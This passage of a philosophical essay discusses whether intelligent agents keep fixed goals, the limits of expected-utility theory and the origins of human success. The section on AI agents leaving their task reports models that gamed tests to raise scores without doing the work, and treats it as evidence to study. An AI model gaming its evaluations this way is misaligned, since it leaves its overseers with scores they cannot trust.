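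Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three conditions hold, the paperclip maximiser can be expected to give up its goal, unless maximising paperclips happens to be morally right. Philosophers dispute each condition, and the combination can't be more probable than the least probable of the three. Even if all three hold, human survival isn't guaranteed. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. In that case, a superintelligent AI that acted morally might turn all matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

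The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view of value and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that an AI which did this would never have had paperclip maximisation as its goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it". The reply assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays the same whatever the agent learns. That assumption is part of the theory he was defending, and it would be false if the three conditions held.

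The circularity matters to whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but not to what it would do if it existed. The formal models give some independent reason to think it is possible, because they describe consistent agents whose goals never respond to moral beliefs. Anyone who accepts the third condition has to say that no sufficiently intelligent agent could fit those models.

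Decision theory makes the third condition look doubtful. *Desire Beyond Belief* explains that the standard theory is compatible with Hume's view that no belief rationally requires a particular desire. The rule that an agent should desire something exactly as much as she believes it to be good conflicts with Hume's view, and in 1988 the philosopher David Lewis argued that it also conflicts with decision theory.

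Suppose the rule applies to Helen's desire to teach. On the version of the theory that Lewis used, finding out that she will teach doesn't change how desirable teaching is to her, because that value was already an average over the ways her life might go if she taught. So, by the rule, finding out that she will teach can't change her probability that teaching is good. But say she starts with a probability of 1/2 that she will teach and an independent probability of 1/2 that teaching is good. If she then learns only that she won't both teach and find that teaching is bad, her probability that teaching is good rises to 2/3. Finding out that she will teach would now raise it to 1, so this ordinary piece of learning is enough to make the rule fail.

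Someone who accepts the third condition can give up the exact rule and claim only that moral knowledge always provides some motive. That claim is more plausible, but the motive may be too weak to stop an agent that could gain an enormous number of paperclips.

Reflection might also limit an agent's goals even if there is no moral truth. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures a goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the agent reflects. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it can settle, or none. If there were a moderate number, Müller and Cannon would be right that reflection restricts goals, but some of the remaining goals could still be terrible for us.

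### Whether it is irrational to let a goal go

Even if there are no moral truths, giving up a final goal might not be a mistake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, distinguishes means-rationality (instrumental rationality) from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. People who predict that AI will protect its goals rely on means-rationality. Southan and his co-authors argue that an agent doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has just by abandoning its goal.

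In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. There seems to be no moment at which she failed, because no one offered her cake while she had the goal.

The best reply comes from a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. Southan et al. argue that Marian is never means-irrational, because by the time she fails to finish the wall, she no longer wants it blue. The critic answers that it is means-irrational to fail to take a necessary means to one's goal, even if the failure to reach the goal comes later. Keeping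 the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall, so Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button.

Brunero makes a related point against another theory in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. He argues that a person who intends something can be instrumentally irrational about it before she starts to act on the intention.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. If she threw away her only brush on the first day, we would call that irrational at once, even though it wouldn't affect the wall until the second. Southan and his co-authors reply that a goal is unlike other means, because once the agent abandons it, there is nothing left to fail at. But on Monday or on the first day, the agent cares about cake or walls. Avoiding failure is a different aim, which an agent could achieve simply by giving up its goals, if it were able to.

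In the discussion, Southan says that the argument isn't a prediction and doesn't depend on any particular utility function. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving the goal up. This claim is more attractive on the "wide-scope" view of means-rationality, which some philosophers hold. On this view, a person who intends an end but not the necessary means is incoherent, and she can fix this by dropping the end. If Helen aims at partnership but refuses to work the weekends it requires, she can become coherent again by giving up that aim.

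An expected-utility maximiser must do more than keep its means coherent with its ends. It must take the option with the highest expected utility by its present utility function, and giving up its goal is usually a worse option. The timing argument may show that instrumental rationality in a loose sense permits goal change, but a maximiser in the first row of the table still isn't permitted to switch.

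Even if the argument succeeds, it gives Helen only an excuse for leaving, not a reason to leave. The same excuse would apply if she suddenly wanted only to collect beer mats.

### Reasoning about ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, it isn't irrational for people to ignore morality when it wouldn't serve their ends. But some philosophers think people can also reason about final ends.

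Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), argues that people reason about their final ends by making vague ends more specific. Suppose that at university Helen wanted a worthwhile career, and took this to mean becoming a partner. After a year with the apprentices, she decides that a worthwhile career is one that leaves other people able to do things they couldn't do before. For her, teaching is now part of what a worthwhile career consists of, not a means to one in the way that an exam is a means to a qualification. The vague end didn't dictate this answer, but Helen can test it by how well it fits the other things she cares about.

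This seems a natural account of many career changes. But it can't describe an ideal utility maximiser, whose utility function already ranks every possible career in full detail. An agent can make its ends more specific only if its preferences have gaps, and the completeness axiom rules gaps out. Even for people, the account explains making an end more specific better than it explains abandoning one. For example, if Helen's goal was always partnership itself, teaching isn't a more specific version of it.

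Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), treats instrumental rationality as the default theory, because every account of rationality includes it and anyone who wants to add to it has to argue for doing so. He thought that nobody had an adequate theory of which goals are rational in themselves, and tentatively proposed some further conditions. Several concern a person's preferences about her preferences. If Helen wants to be a partner but wishes she didn't, her desires conflict and she has a reason to change one of them. But she could give up the wish instead of the ambition, so the conflict alone doesn't give her a reason to teach.

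Nozick also thought that actions can have symbolic utility, value that comes from what they stand for. Helen might stay because leaving would stand for letting down her father, who never had the chance to finish school. This helps explain why people hold on to goals that no longer bring them much, but it doesn't show that they should. A paperclip maximiser also needn't value any action for what it symbolises.

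*The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) takes the most radical position, denying that there is a distinct kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. As Wallace (2005) summarises the view in *Comment on Raz*, our reasons for pursuing an end are already reasons for doing what would help us achieve it. On this view, some dispositions help people achieve whatever they set out to do, but they don't amount to a separate form of rationality. So wanting to be a partner doesn't by itself give Helen a reason to work at weekends. If partnership is worth having, its value gives her one, and if she discovers that it isn't, she has a reason to stop.

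Raz supports this with the example of a teacher. If the teacher believes that he ought to care about how well he teaches but doesn't care, he shows weakness in adopting ends. If he does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write any, he shows weakness again. Philosophers call the second failure instrumental irrationality, and Raz thinks the same weakness can cause both. But two failures can have the same cause and still be different, as when tiredness makes someone misspell a word and add up a bill wrongly.

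Raz's view rests on the assumption that facts about the value of actions are reasons for or against them, as he says in a later reply to critics. Given that assumption, even a paperclip maximiser could have a reason to change its final goal, since a world full of paperclips has little value. But the maximiser could have a reason in this sense and never act on it. Häggström's argument is about what the maximiser would do, so he could accept that it has such a reason and still expect it to go on making paperclips.

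### Why evidence changes beliefs and not desires

When an expected-utility maximiser learns something, it changes its probabilities and keeps its utility function, so it can learn a great deal about the world without giving up its goal. But Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from changing its utility function and keeping its probabilities instead.

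Suppose Helen thinks it equally likely that a partner's work is interesting or dull. Staying has a utility of 10 for her if it is interesting and 0 if it is dull, and teaching has a utility of 4 either way. Then a partner tells her that he is bored. She thinks the probability that he would say this is 0.8 if the work is dull and 0.2 if it is interesting, so the overall probability was 0.5. In the ordinary way, she lowers her probability that the work is interesting to 0.2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for such changes, also permits a different calculation:

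$$p(s \mid E)\,u(a,s) = p(s)\left[\frac{p(E \mid s)}{p(E)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

Here *E* is the evidence, and the term in brackets is a new utility. Helen can leave her probabilities at 0.5, multiply every utility that depends on interesting work by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and multiply every utility that depends on dull work by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| | Before the conversation | Changing only probabilities | Changing only utilities |
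|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 |
| Teach | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 4 | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 4 |

She would choose to teach under either method, so her choice doesn't reveal which one she used. The obvious reason for changing beliefs is that they can be right or wrong about the world. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* notes that we apply "right" and "wrong" more readily to beliefs than to values. Vassend nevertheless argues that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires on evidence, and that there are good arguments for updating utilities too.

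The calculation doesn't help Müller and Cannon much. Helen's new utilities come entirely from evidence about partners' work, and they lead her to the same choice her old utilities would have recommended. A paperclip maximiser that handled evidence this way would constantly change its utility function but keep making paperclips. An agent would choose differently only if its utilities changed in a way that no change in probabilities could match. But the calculation does make it harder to conclude from an agent's choices alone that its utility function stayed fixed.

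### A deeper goal that never changed

A defender of the fixed-goal picture can say that Helen may always have wanted to do the most worthwhile work she could find. Partnership was then only her best guess at what that was, and she changed the guess when she learned more. Häggström replied to Lindenfors in the same way.

Someone can redescribe any change of goal as the pursuit of one fixed goal. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* considers an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. We can say that its goal changed, or that its goal was always "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". The post compares this with an order for cups that are "grue", meaning green until 2025 and blue after that. If the only evidence is what the agent made in each year, both descriptions fit, and no further record of what it made could refute the claim that some fixed goal explains it all. The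 same difficulty arose over Ann's trades.

We can test the redescription if it includes a claim about what the agent wanted before the change. If wire was going to be scarce, an agent that had always wanted paperclips from 2025 onwards, and knew it, would have started collecting wire in 2024. An agent whose goal simply changed would have used the wire for something else, or tried to prevent the change. Similarly, if Helen at 25 wanted the most worthwhile work she could find, she should have been curious about other careers and wary of promises that tied her to accountancy. If she instead avoided anyone who might put her off accountancy, and would gladly have signed a contract that made leaving impossible, then the claim that she was always looking for the most worthwhile work is false.

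The defender can still invent a fixed goal that fits these facts, such as pursuing partnership single-mindedly until the age of 37 and then keeping an open mind. But this goal explains no more than saying that the person changed their mind, and nobody could have identified it in advance. No test could refute the general claim that there is always some deeper goal, even though a test could refute a specific redescription like this one.

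The philosopher Brian Kim draws on research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision. If so, Helen may have had no stored ranking of careers to consult at 25, and there may have been no fact about what she most deeply wanted. That would count against a fixed goal as a description of her psychology, but not against using one to summarise her choices.

Where an agent really has the deeper goal, that goal may also give Müller and Cannon much of what they wanted. An agent that wants to do whatever is most worthwhile has a reason to question its ambitions, because questioning them serves the goal it already has. But it can't maximise that goal until it has a way to tell what is worthwhile. Helen could list every career open to her, with exact probabilities for how each would turn out, and still have no utilities to assign to the outcomes.

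## Whether expected-utility theory can say which problem to solve

An expected-utility calculation also can't produce Helen's list of careers. It takes its acts, states and outcomes as given and only ranks the acts. If Helen hasn't thought of teaching, the calculation won't add it to her list.

The forager's table has the same limitation. Suppose a root that grows all around her camp makes people ill, so everyone avoids it. Soaking it overnight in running water would make it safe, and a morning's digging would then bring in 8 units of food.

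| | Patch A has food (0.6) | Patch A is bare (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to patch A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Go to patch B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Soak the root (missing from her table) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

She calculates correctly and goes to patch A. Checking her arithmetic or estimating her probabilities more carefully would never produce the third row. Calculating the value of a computation wouldn't produce it either, because that formula averages over results she can already imagine. A state can also be missing, such as one in which a landslide has blocked the path to patch B.

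Leonard Savage thought one kind of gap in a decision problem was easy to fill. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. If she also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, we can split each of the two states, good egg and rotten egg, into two more. The forager could do the same if she wondered whether soaking makes the root safe, but she would first have to think of soaking.

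### Small worlds

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first means considering every possible plan for the rest of your life, in every state the world might be in, and choosing one now. Savage called this the grand decision and thought it ridiculous as practical advice, because nobody can plan even a picnic that thoroughly. People instead isolate a manageable problem, which he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one where you can't cross some bridges in advance.

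The outcomes in a small world are simplifications. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. "Owning the convertible" is an outcome in this small world, but in the grand world it is a gamble, because its value to Jones depends on whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm and whether his family stays healthy.

This simplification can distort the calculation. Suppose the forager thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be wet or dry. A neighbour offers her a choice between a basket of nuts if it is dry and a basket if it is wet. Nuts gathered on a dry day keep for months, so a basket of them has a utility of 12, while wet nuts soon go mouldy and a basket has a utility of 4. If her table has a single outcome called "a basket of nuts", with the average utility of 8, both offers have an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4. In fact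 the dry-day offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 = 6, and the wet-day offer has one of only 0.5 × 4 = 2.

An observer who used the same table would wrongly conclude that the forager thinks the probability of a dry day is 3/4. She would be just as happy with the dry-day offer as with a 3/4 chance of a basket whatever the weather, since 0.75 × 8 is also 6. Savage showed that choices within a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. The probabilities are right if the difference in value between any two outcomes is the same, on average, whichever small-world state occurs. But checking this requires knowledge of the grand world, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

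According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, a later theorem by Joyce achieves Savage's aim of applying expected utility to summary worlds. Joyce drops the assumption that, for every outcome, some act produces it in every state, so "a basket of nuts on a dry day" can be an outcome with its own utility. This lets the forager correct her table once she has noticed that weather affects the value of nuts, but it doesn't help her notice this.

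Problems can also affect each other. The forager might decide to rely on patch A, then lend her stored nuts to a neighbour who plans to repay her from patch A. Each gamble may look good in its own table, but if patch A is bare, she loses both. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows that, under Savage's axioms, maximising expected utility within each small world is optimal only if the gambles in different small worlds are independent. Otherwise, the axioms imply a more complicated rule, whose special cases include theories that economists proposed to explain elation and disappointment. So a person who seems to violate expected-utility theory may be following it in a bigger problem than the one the experimenter wrote down.

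In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concludes that people construct small worlds rather than find them. He sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a person's decision with a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. This seems right about the forager. The analogy fits her choice between the patches well, but it doesn't fit her discovery that she could soak the root.

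### What consistency requires

Many economists now apply Savage's theory to every decision. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) compares this to insisting that the Earth is flat because Euclid's geometry works in a small field.

Binmore reads Savage as explaining where an agent's initial probabilities, her prior, should come from. The agent imagines each way events might unfold and asks what she would believe afterwards. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to those she is more confident about. She can then summarise them all in one prior and recover any of them with Bayes' theorem. On this reading, forming the prior takes a lot of thought about the future, and updating it is only routine calculation.

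An agent can do this only if she can foresee everything she might learn. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds near that of light don't simply add together. When something happens that an agent had never considered, it may make sense for her to reconsider beliefs that she would have kept if she had followed Bayes' theorem.

A defender can reply that the agent should still be consistent after she has reconsidered. That is plausible, but the theory then applies before and after the surprise and doesn't cover how she reconsiders in between.

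### The frame problem

AI researchers met a version of this difficulty when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. Suppose a robot carries a lamp from the kitchen to the hall. Its program includes the rule that an object is in whatever room the robot has carried it to. This rule doesn't imply that the lamp is still green or that the kitchen window is still shut. A programmer could add a statement for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, but with 50 actions and 1,000 facts, she would need nearly 50,000 statements.

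It is much easier to let the robot assume that everything stays the same unless it has reason to think otherwise. But in ordinary logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so the robot could not withdraw this assumption when it turned out to be wrong. Müller explains that the technical problem therefore requires a non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. The robot can then conclude that the kitchen is still bright, and withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the lamp was the only light.

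This leaves the question of how the robot knows that the lamp's brightness matters and its colour doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a broader version of the frame problem, which is how an agent can find out what is relevant to its task. Almost anything can be relevant in some situation. The lamp's colour would matter if the robot's owner were choosing curtains. The agent can't check every fact for relevance, because this would take as long as considering every fact.

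Jerry Fodor called the most general version of the problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that a mind made of separate parts, each with access to only some of the available evidence, is irrational because it neglects relevant evidence. Müller replies that no agent can attend to everything relevant, so rationality can't require it. He doubts that anyone has stated Fodor's problem without making dubious assumptions about what rationality demands.

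Müller's reply deals with the demand for perfection, but agents still differ in how well they choose what to ignore. He illustrates these differences with animals that want to get past a window. A fly keeps bumping into the glass. A cobra tries to go round it, and a cat may remember the obstacle from last time and take another route at once. A chimpanzee might realise that a stone would break the glass, while a human might look for the key to the door. We could write a table of acts for each animal and find that each chose the best act in its own table, so the human and the fly would differ mostly in which acts their tables contain.

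A longer table isn't always better, and resource rationality can explain why the forager should consider only a few things. But to work out which few, she would have to compare the value of considering different things, and she can do that only for things she has already thought of.

### When optimising loses to equal division

Even an agent with a complete list of options may have a poor model of their consequences. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among investments if an investor cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared Markowitz's model and 13 refinements of it with dividing the money equally, using seven sets of data on actual returns. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division.

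An earlier draft by the same economists, *1/N* (2006), explains the method in detail. For each month, they estimated what a model needed from the previous 120 months, let the model choose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month. They judged the portfolios partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. These are the monthly ratios in the draft for Markowitz's original model on two of the datasets:

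| Investments | Markowitz's model with hindsight | Equal division | Markowitz's model using past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Stock markets of different countries | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |

Optimising wins easily with hindsight, but without it, errors in the estimates more than cancel the benefit. The draft gives the example of two investments that both return 8 per cent a year on average, have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and almost always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.99). The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor estimates the first return at 9 per cent instead of 8, the model's optimal portfolio has 635 per cent of her money in the first investment and −535 per cent in the second, which means borrowing and selling more than five times her wealth in the second to buy more of the first.

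DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data Markowitz's original model would need before it could be expected to beat equal division. For figures typical of US shares, the model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 investments and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the study to argue for simple rules. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. Equal division doesn't use past returns, so misleading ones can't affect it. This is an advantage when returns are hard to predict, there are many investments and there isn't much data. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls this a great story about simple heuristics but says it gets "messier" if one follows up the research behind it. Economists have since reported that optimising strategies with better estimates of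 risk often beat equal division. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in a paper titled *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and said they weren't recommending it.

A Bayesian can reasonably reply to Gigerenzer that the investor's mistake was to treat her estimate of 9 per cent as certain. If the two investments have equal true returns, ten years of data would show a gap of a percentage point or more about a quarter of the time, assuming normally distributed returns that are independent from year to year. So she should combine the data with what she believed beforehand. If she initially expected the true returns to differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, then after seeing a one-point gap she would expect a true gap of about 0.012 points. By the same formula,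 she would then invest 57 per cent in one and 43 per cent in the other, which is close to equal division. She would still be maximising expected utility, but with a better model.

The reply depends heavily on the prior. If she had initially expected a difference of about one point, the formula would put about 375 per cent in the first investment and −275 per cent in the second. Several of the 14 models were Bayesian, and in the 2006 draft they did no better overall than equal division. One can always answer that their priors were poor, but then the hard part of the investor's problem is choosing a prior, which the calculation takes as given.

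The study shows that a maximiser with a slightly wrong model can do much worse than someone who doesn't maximise at all. This doesn't refute the claim that people ought to maximise expected utility. DeMiguel and colleagues found that optimising should do better when there is plenty of data, few investments, and a lot to gain from the best portfolio. Gigerenzer and the Bayesian could both accept this, but an investor would still have to judge whether her situation met those conditions.

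Equal division is a simple rule, but like expected-utility theory, it can be applied only after someone has listed the options. DeMiguel and colleagues trace it to a fourth-century rabbi, Issac bar Aha, who advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Someone who followed the rule but listed cloth and grain separately, instead of together as "merchandise", would put half her wealth in merchandise rather than a third.

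### Replies from the utility theorist

A utility theorist can allow for options that an agent hasn't thought of by adding a row called "look for something new". If the forager has found a useful food on one exploratory morning in twenty, she can estimate what another such morning is worth and sensibly use that estimate to decide when to explore. But the estimate treats all undiscovered possibilities alike, so it gives her no reason to experiment with the root rather than with bark or clay. It also depends on the assumption that the future will be about as rich in discoveries as the past.

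Models of growing awareness describe how an agent should change her probabilities after a discovery. Binmore proposes that she keep her old probabilities for events she already had in mind, and give each new event a lower and an upper probability. Suppose the forager finds tooth marks at patch A and realises for the first time that monkeys might get there before her. The new event "patch A has food and the monkeys have left it alone" is part of the old event "patch A has food", so its probability can't be higher than 0.6. Her old beliefs are consistent with the monkeys taking everything, so the new event's lower probability is 0.

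Binmore evaluates a gamble by averaging the two probabilities. Their arithmetic mean is 0.3, which gives patch A an expected utility of 3, so the forager goes to patch B. He finds the geometric mean more attractive, and it makes patch A worth nothing to her until she learns more. The choice of average is an additional assumption. More importantly, the model starts after she has seen the tooth marks and thought of monkeys, so it describes what to do with a new idea without explaining how she came up with it.

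A more ambitious reply starts with a prior over so many models that nothing is left out. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Its actions can be elementary movements, so nobody needs to list "soak the root" as an option. AIXI would consider every sequence of movements, including the long one that amounts to soaking the root.

AIXI is the best answer to the claim that expected-utility theory can't discover new options, because it turns discovery into a search through sequences of movements. But the search is enormous. With only ten possible movements at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred steps, and digging up a root and carrying it to the stream takes many more steps than that. An agent with limited time must decide which sequences to consider, which is the frame problem again. AIXI also takes its movements, observations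 and rewards as given, and its prior depends on the choice of reference machine.

Binmore objects more generally to priors that depend only on the list of possible states. A common prior of this kind gives every state the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. If the forager's states are "soaking makes the root safe" and "it doesn't", each gets 1/2. If she splits the second into "it makes the root less poisonous but still unsafe" and "it has no effect", the probability that soaking makes it safe falls to 1/3, although she has learned nothing. Binmore asks how someone who knows nothing about which states are likely could be certain that her list is right.

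Finally, a system can learn which features of a situation matter. Early AI programmers wrote down the facts a program should consider, while a modern neural network learns how to represent its inputs during training. This has removed much of the practical difficulty that the frame problem caused for early AI. For example, a language model can suggest soaking a bitter root although nobody wrote a rule for when to do so.

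Training still needs data and a measure of success, and both affect what a system learns to treat as relevant. A Go program trained only on Go may develop subtle ways of judging a position, but nothing in its training would lead it to represent the person it is playing against. The language model's suggestion probably comes from people who had already soaked bitter roots and written about it. Müller lists relevance among the remaining weaknesses of machine learning, and adds that these weaknesses may be quite similar to those of human choice.

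Defenders can fairly say that no rival theory explains where new options come from either. Calling the ability "general intelligence" names it without explaining it. Müller tentatively suggests that creativity involves moving between different spaces of relevance, which is helpful but doesn't explain how anyone does it. So although the gap in expected-utility theory doesn't show that a rival is correct, it does show that an account of intelligence needs something besides the rule for choosing among options, even if that is a very efficient kind of search.

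### AI agents that leave their assigned task

In 2021, Müller and Cannon argued that a machine has to step outside its task to be dangerous, and they thought a machine able to do this could probably also question its goals. Their examples were imaginary. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent models had sometimes got high scores on its tasks by exploiting weaknesses in the tests instead of doing the work.

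The models in METR's report seem to have widened the frame while keeping the same goal. A person can leave a chessboard to find a way of cheating, or because someone has collapsed in the next room. Müller and Cannon mention the second kind of case, in which a player feels obliged to stop for something more important. The models did something closer to the first, because they considered actions that the testers had meant to exclude, and those actions raised the score.

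Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through kinds that can widen the frame to some extent, to unlimited consideration of goals. They add that engineers might find a "middle way" between the extremes. METR's report is some evidence that systems can act as if they were in the middle. It is also some evidence that a system can step outside its assigned task without showing ethical restraint, and Müller and Cannon didn't claim otherwise.

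However, the models may not have widened their own frame, even though they went outside the task as the testers understood it. If training rewarded high scores however a model obtained them, the problem the model learned to solve may already have included the test's weaknesses. Exploiting those weaknesses would then need no more insight than any other move, such as capturing a piece.

The behaviour also doesn't show whether a model evaluated its goal, because a model that judged the score worth pursuing would act the same way as one that never considered the question. Müller and Cannon's claim is about what a general intelligence can do, so even a long record of agents pursuing high scores wouldn't show that they couldn't question that goal. It wouldn't show that they had goals in Müller's demanding sense either, since a system could exploit a test without the score mattering to it.

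It isn't even clear which goal stayed the same. The model may have pursued the score, tried to satisfy the testers and misjudged what they wanted, or followed a habit that training had rewarded. Researchers could separate these explanations, for example, by telling the model that nobody will use the score, or that the testers would prefer an honest failure. A model that still exploits the test after both messages probably isn't trying to please the testers, but it might be following a habit or pursuing the score for its own sake. To tell which, researchers would need to know more about how it reached its decision.

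## Whether instrumental rationality explains human success

We can't tell from a species' success how its members made their decisions, just as we can't tell from a model's high score how it made its decisions. People may have spread across the world because each of them was good at finding means to ends, or because they relied on tools and customs that none of them could have invented alone.

One part of the human success to be explained is geographic range. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago they lived in nearly every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. The other great apes live only in tropical Africa and South-East Asia.

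Population size is another part of human success. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the human population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand, compared with over eight billion today. By the usual estimates, all the other great apes together number fewer than a million. Humans also have more advanced technology. A chimpanzee can strip a twig and fish for termites with it, but no nonhuman ape makes anything like a kayak.

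These successes happened at different times. People reached the Arctic and the tip of South America as foragers. Most population growth came after farming began, and the population reached a billion only around 1800. Modern science may explain much of the growth since then, but not how people learned to live in the Arctic.

### Looking like a maximiser

The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada hunted caribou with bows made from driftwood, horn and antler, which are poor materials for the purpose. They made the bows short, thin from front to back, and wide near the centre. An unstrung bow curved away from the archer, which let it store more energy when strung. Drawing a bow stretches its back, and wood is weak under tension, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew there.

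An engineer who wanted the most power from these materials would choose a similar design. We can therefore describe the bow-maker as maximising utility, but this doesn't show that anyone calculated, just as it doesn't for the forager who goes wherever her mother used to go. To explain how the Inuit came to have good bows, we need to know what produced the design. One person may have worked it out, or many generations may have kept whichever bows shot best.

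A complicated design isn't proof of intelligence either, since weaverbirds build complicated nests. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, observe that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of animals with limited cognitive abilities and no cultural learning. An account of human success therefore has to explain how quickly people developed their artefacts.

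We can test the two explanations by looking at more than the finished tool. If individual reasoning explains most of human success, capable people should manage in an unfamiliar place without local teachers, a group that loses a useful tool should be able to reinvent it, and people should usually understand why their tools work.

### Reasoning, language and cooperation

Pinker's 2010 article *The cognitive niche* gives the best-known case for individual reasoning as the explanation of human success. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences over many generations. People can find a way round a defence within their own lifetimes by reasoning about cause and effect, and their prey can't evolve a new defence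 fast enough. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called this way of life the cognitive niche.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They light a crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke into the burrow. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which they block with earth. They then listen at the ground for the animal and dig. Once, when several holes had missed the burrow, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the entrance and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine on the ground to show how far along the burrow to dig, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

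The man with the vine had a goal and found a way to achieve it by picturing something he couldn't see. This is instrumental intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, whether or not he attached a probability to anything. Pinker thinks such reasoning evolved together with language and with cooperation between unrelated people, and that each made the others more useful. He doesn't claim that the reasoning is enough by itself. Knowledge is a good thing to trade because it is valuable to the receiver and the giver loses little by sharing it. Someone who teaches another person to fish still knows how to fish, unlike someone who gives away a fish and no longer has it.

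Pinker also cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies produce less food than they eat until about 18, and that their output peaks at 32. Hunting evidently takes a long time to learn. But the data don't show how much of that time men spend working things out and how much they spend copying their elders.

Pinker accepts that the armadillo hunters inherited some of their methods. He disagrees with Boyd and colleagues about emphasis, since he thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

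### More than one person could invent

Boyd and colleagues agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. But they deny that this explains our ecological success, because no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one of the habitats people occupy. On their account, which they call the cultural niche, people succeed through cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technology that improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

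They ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. You need clothes, and the best material is caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. You have to sew it with sinew thread, using a needle that makes holes narrower than the thread. There are no trees, so you need a stone lamp that burns seal fat. To get the fat, you must find a seal's breathing hole in the sea ice, cover most of it with snow, and leave a bit of down over the gap. Then you stand still in the dark, perhaps for hours, until the down moves.

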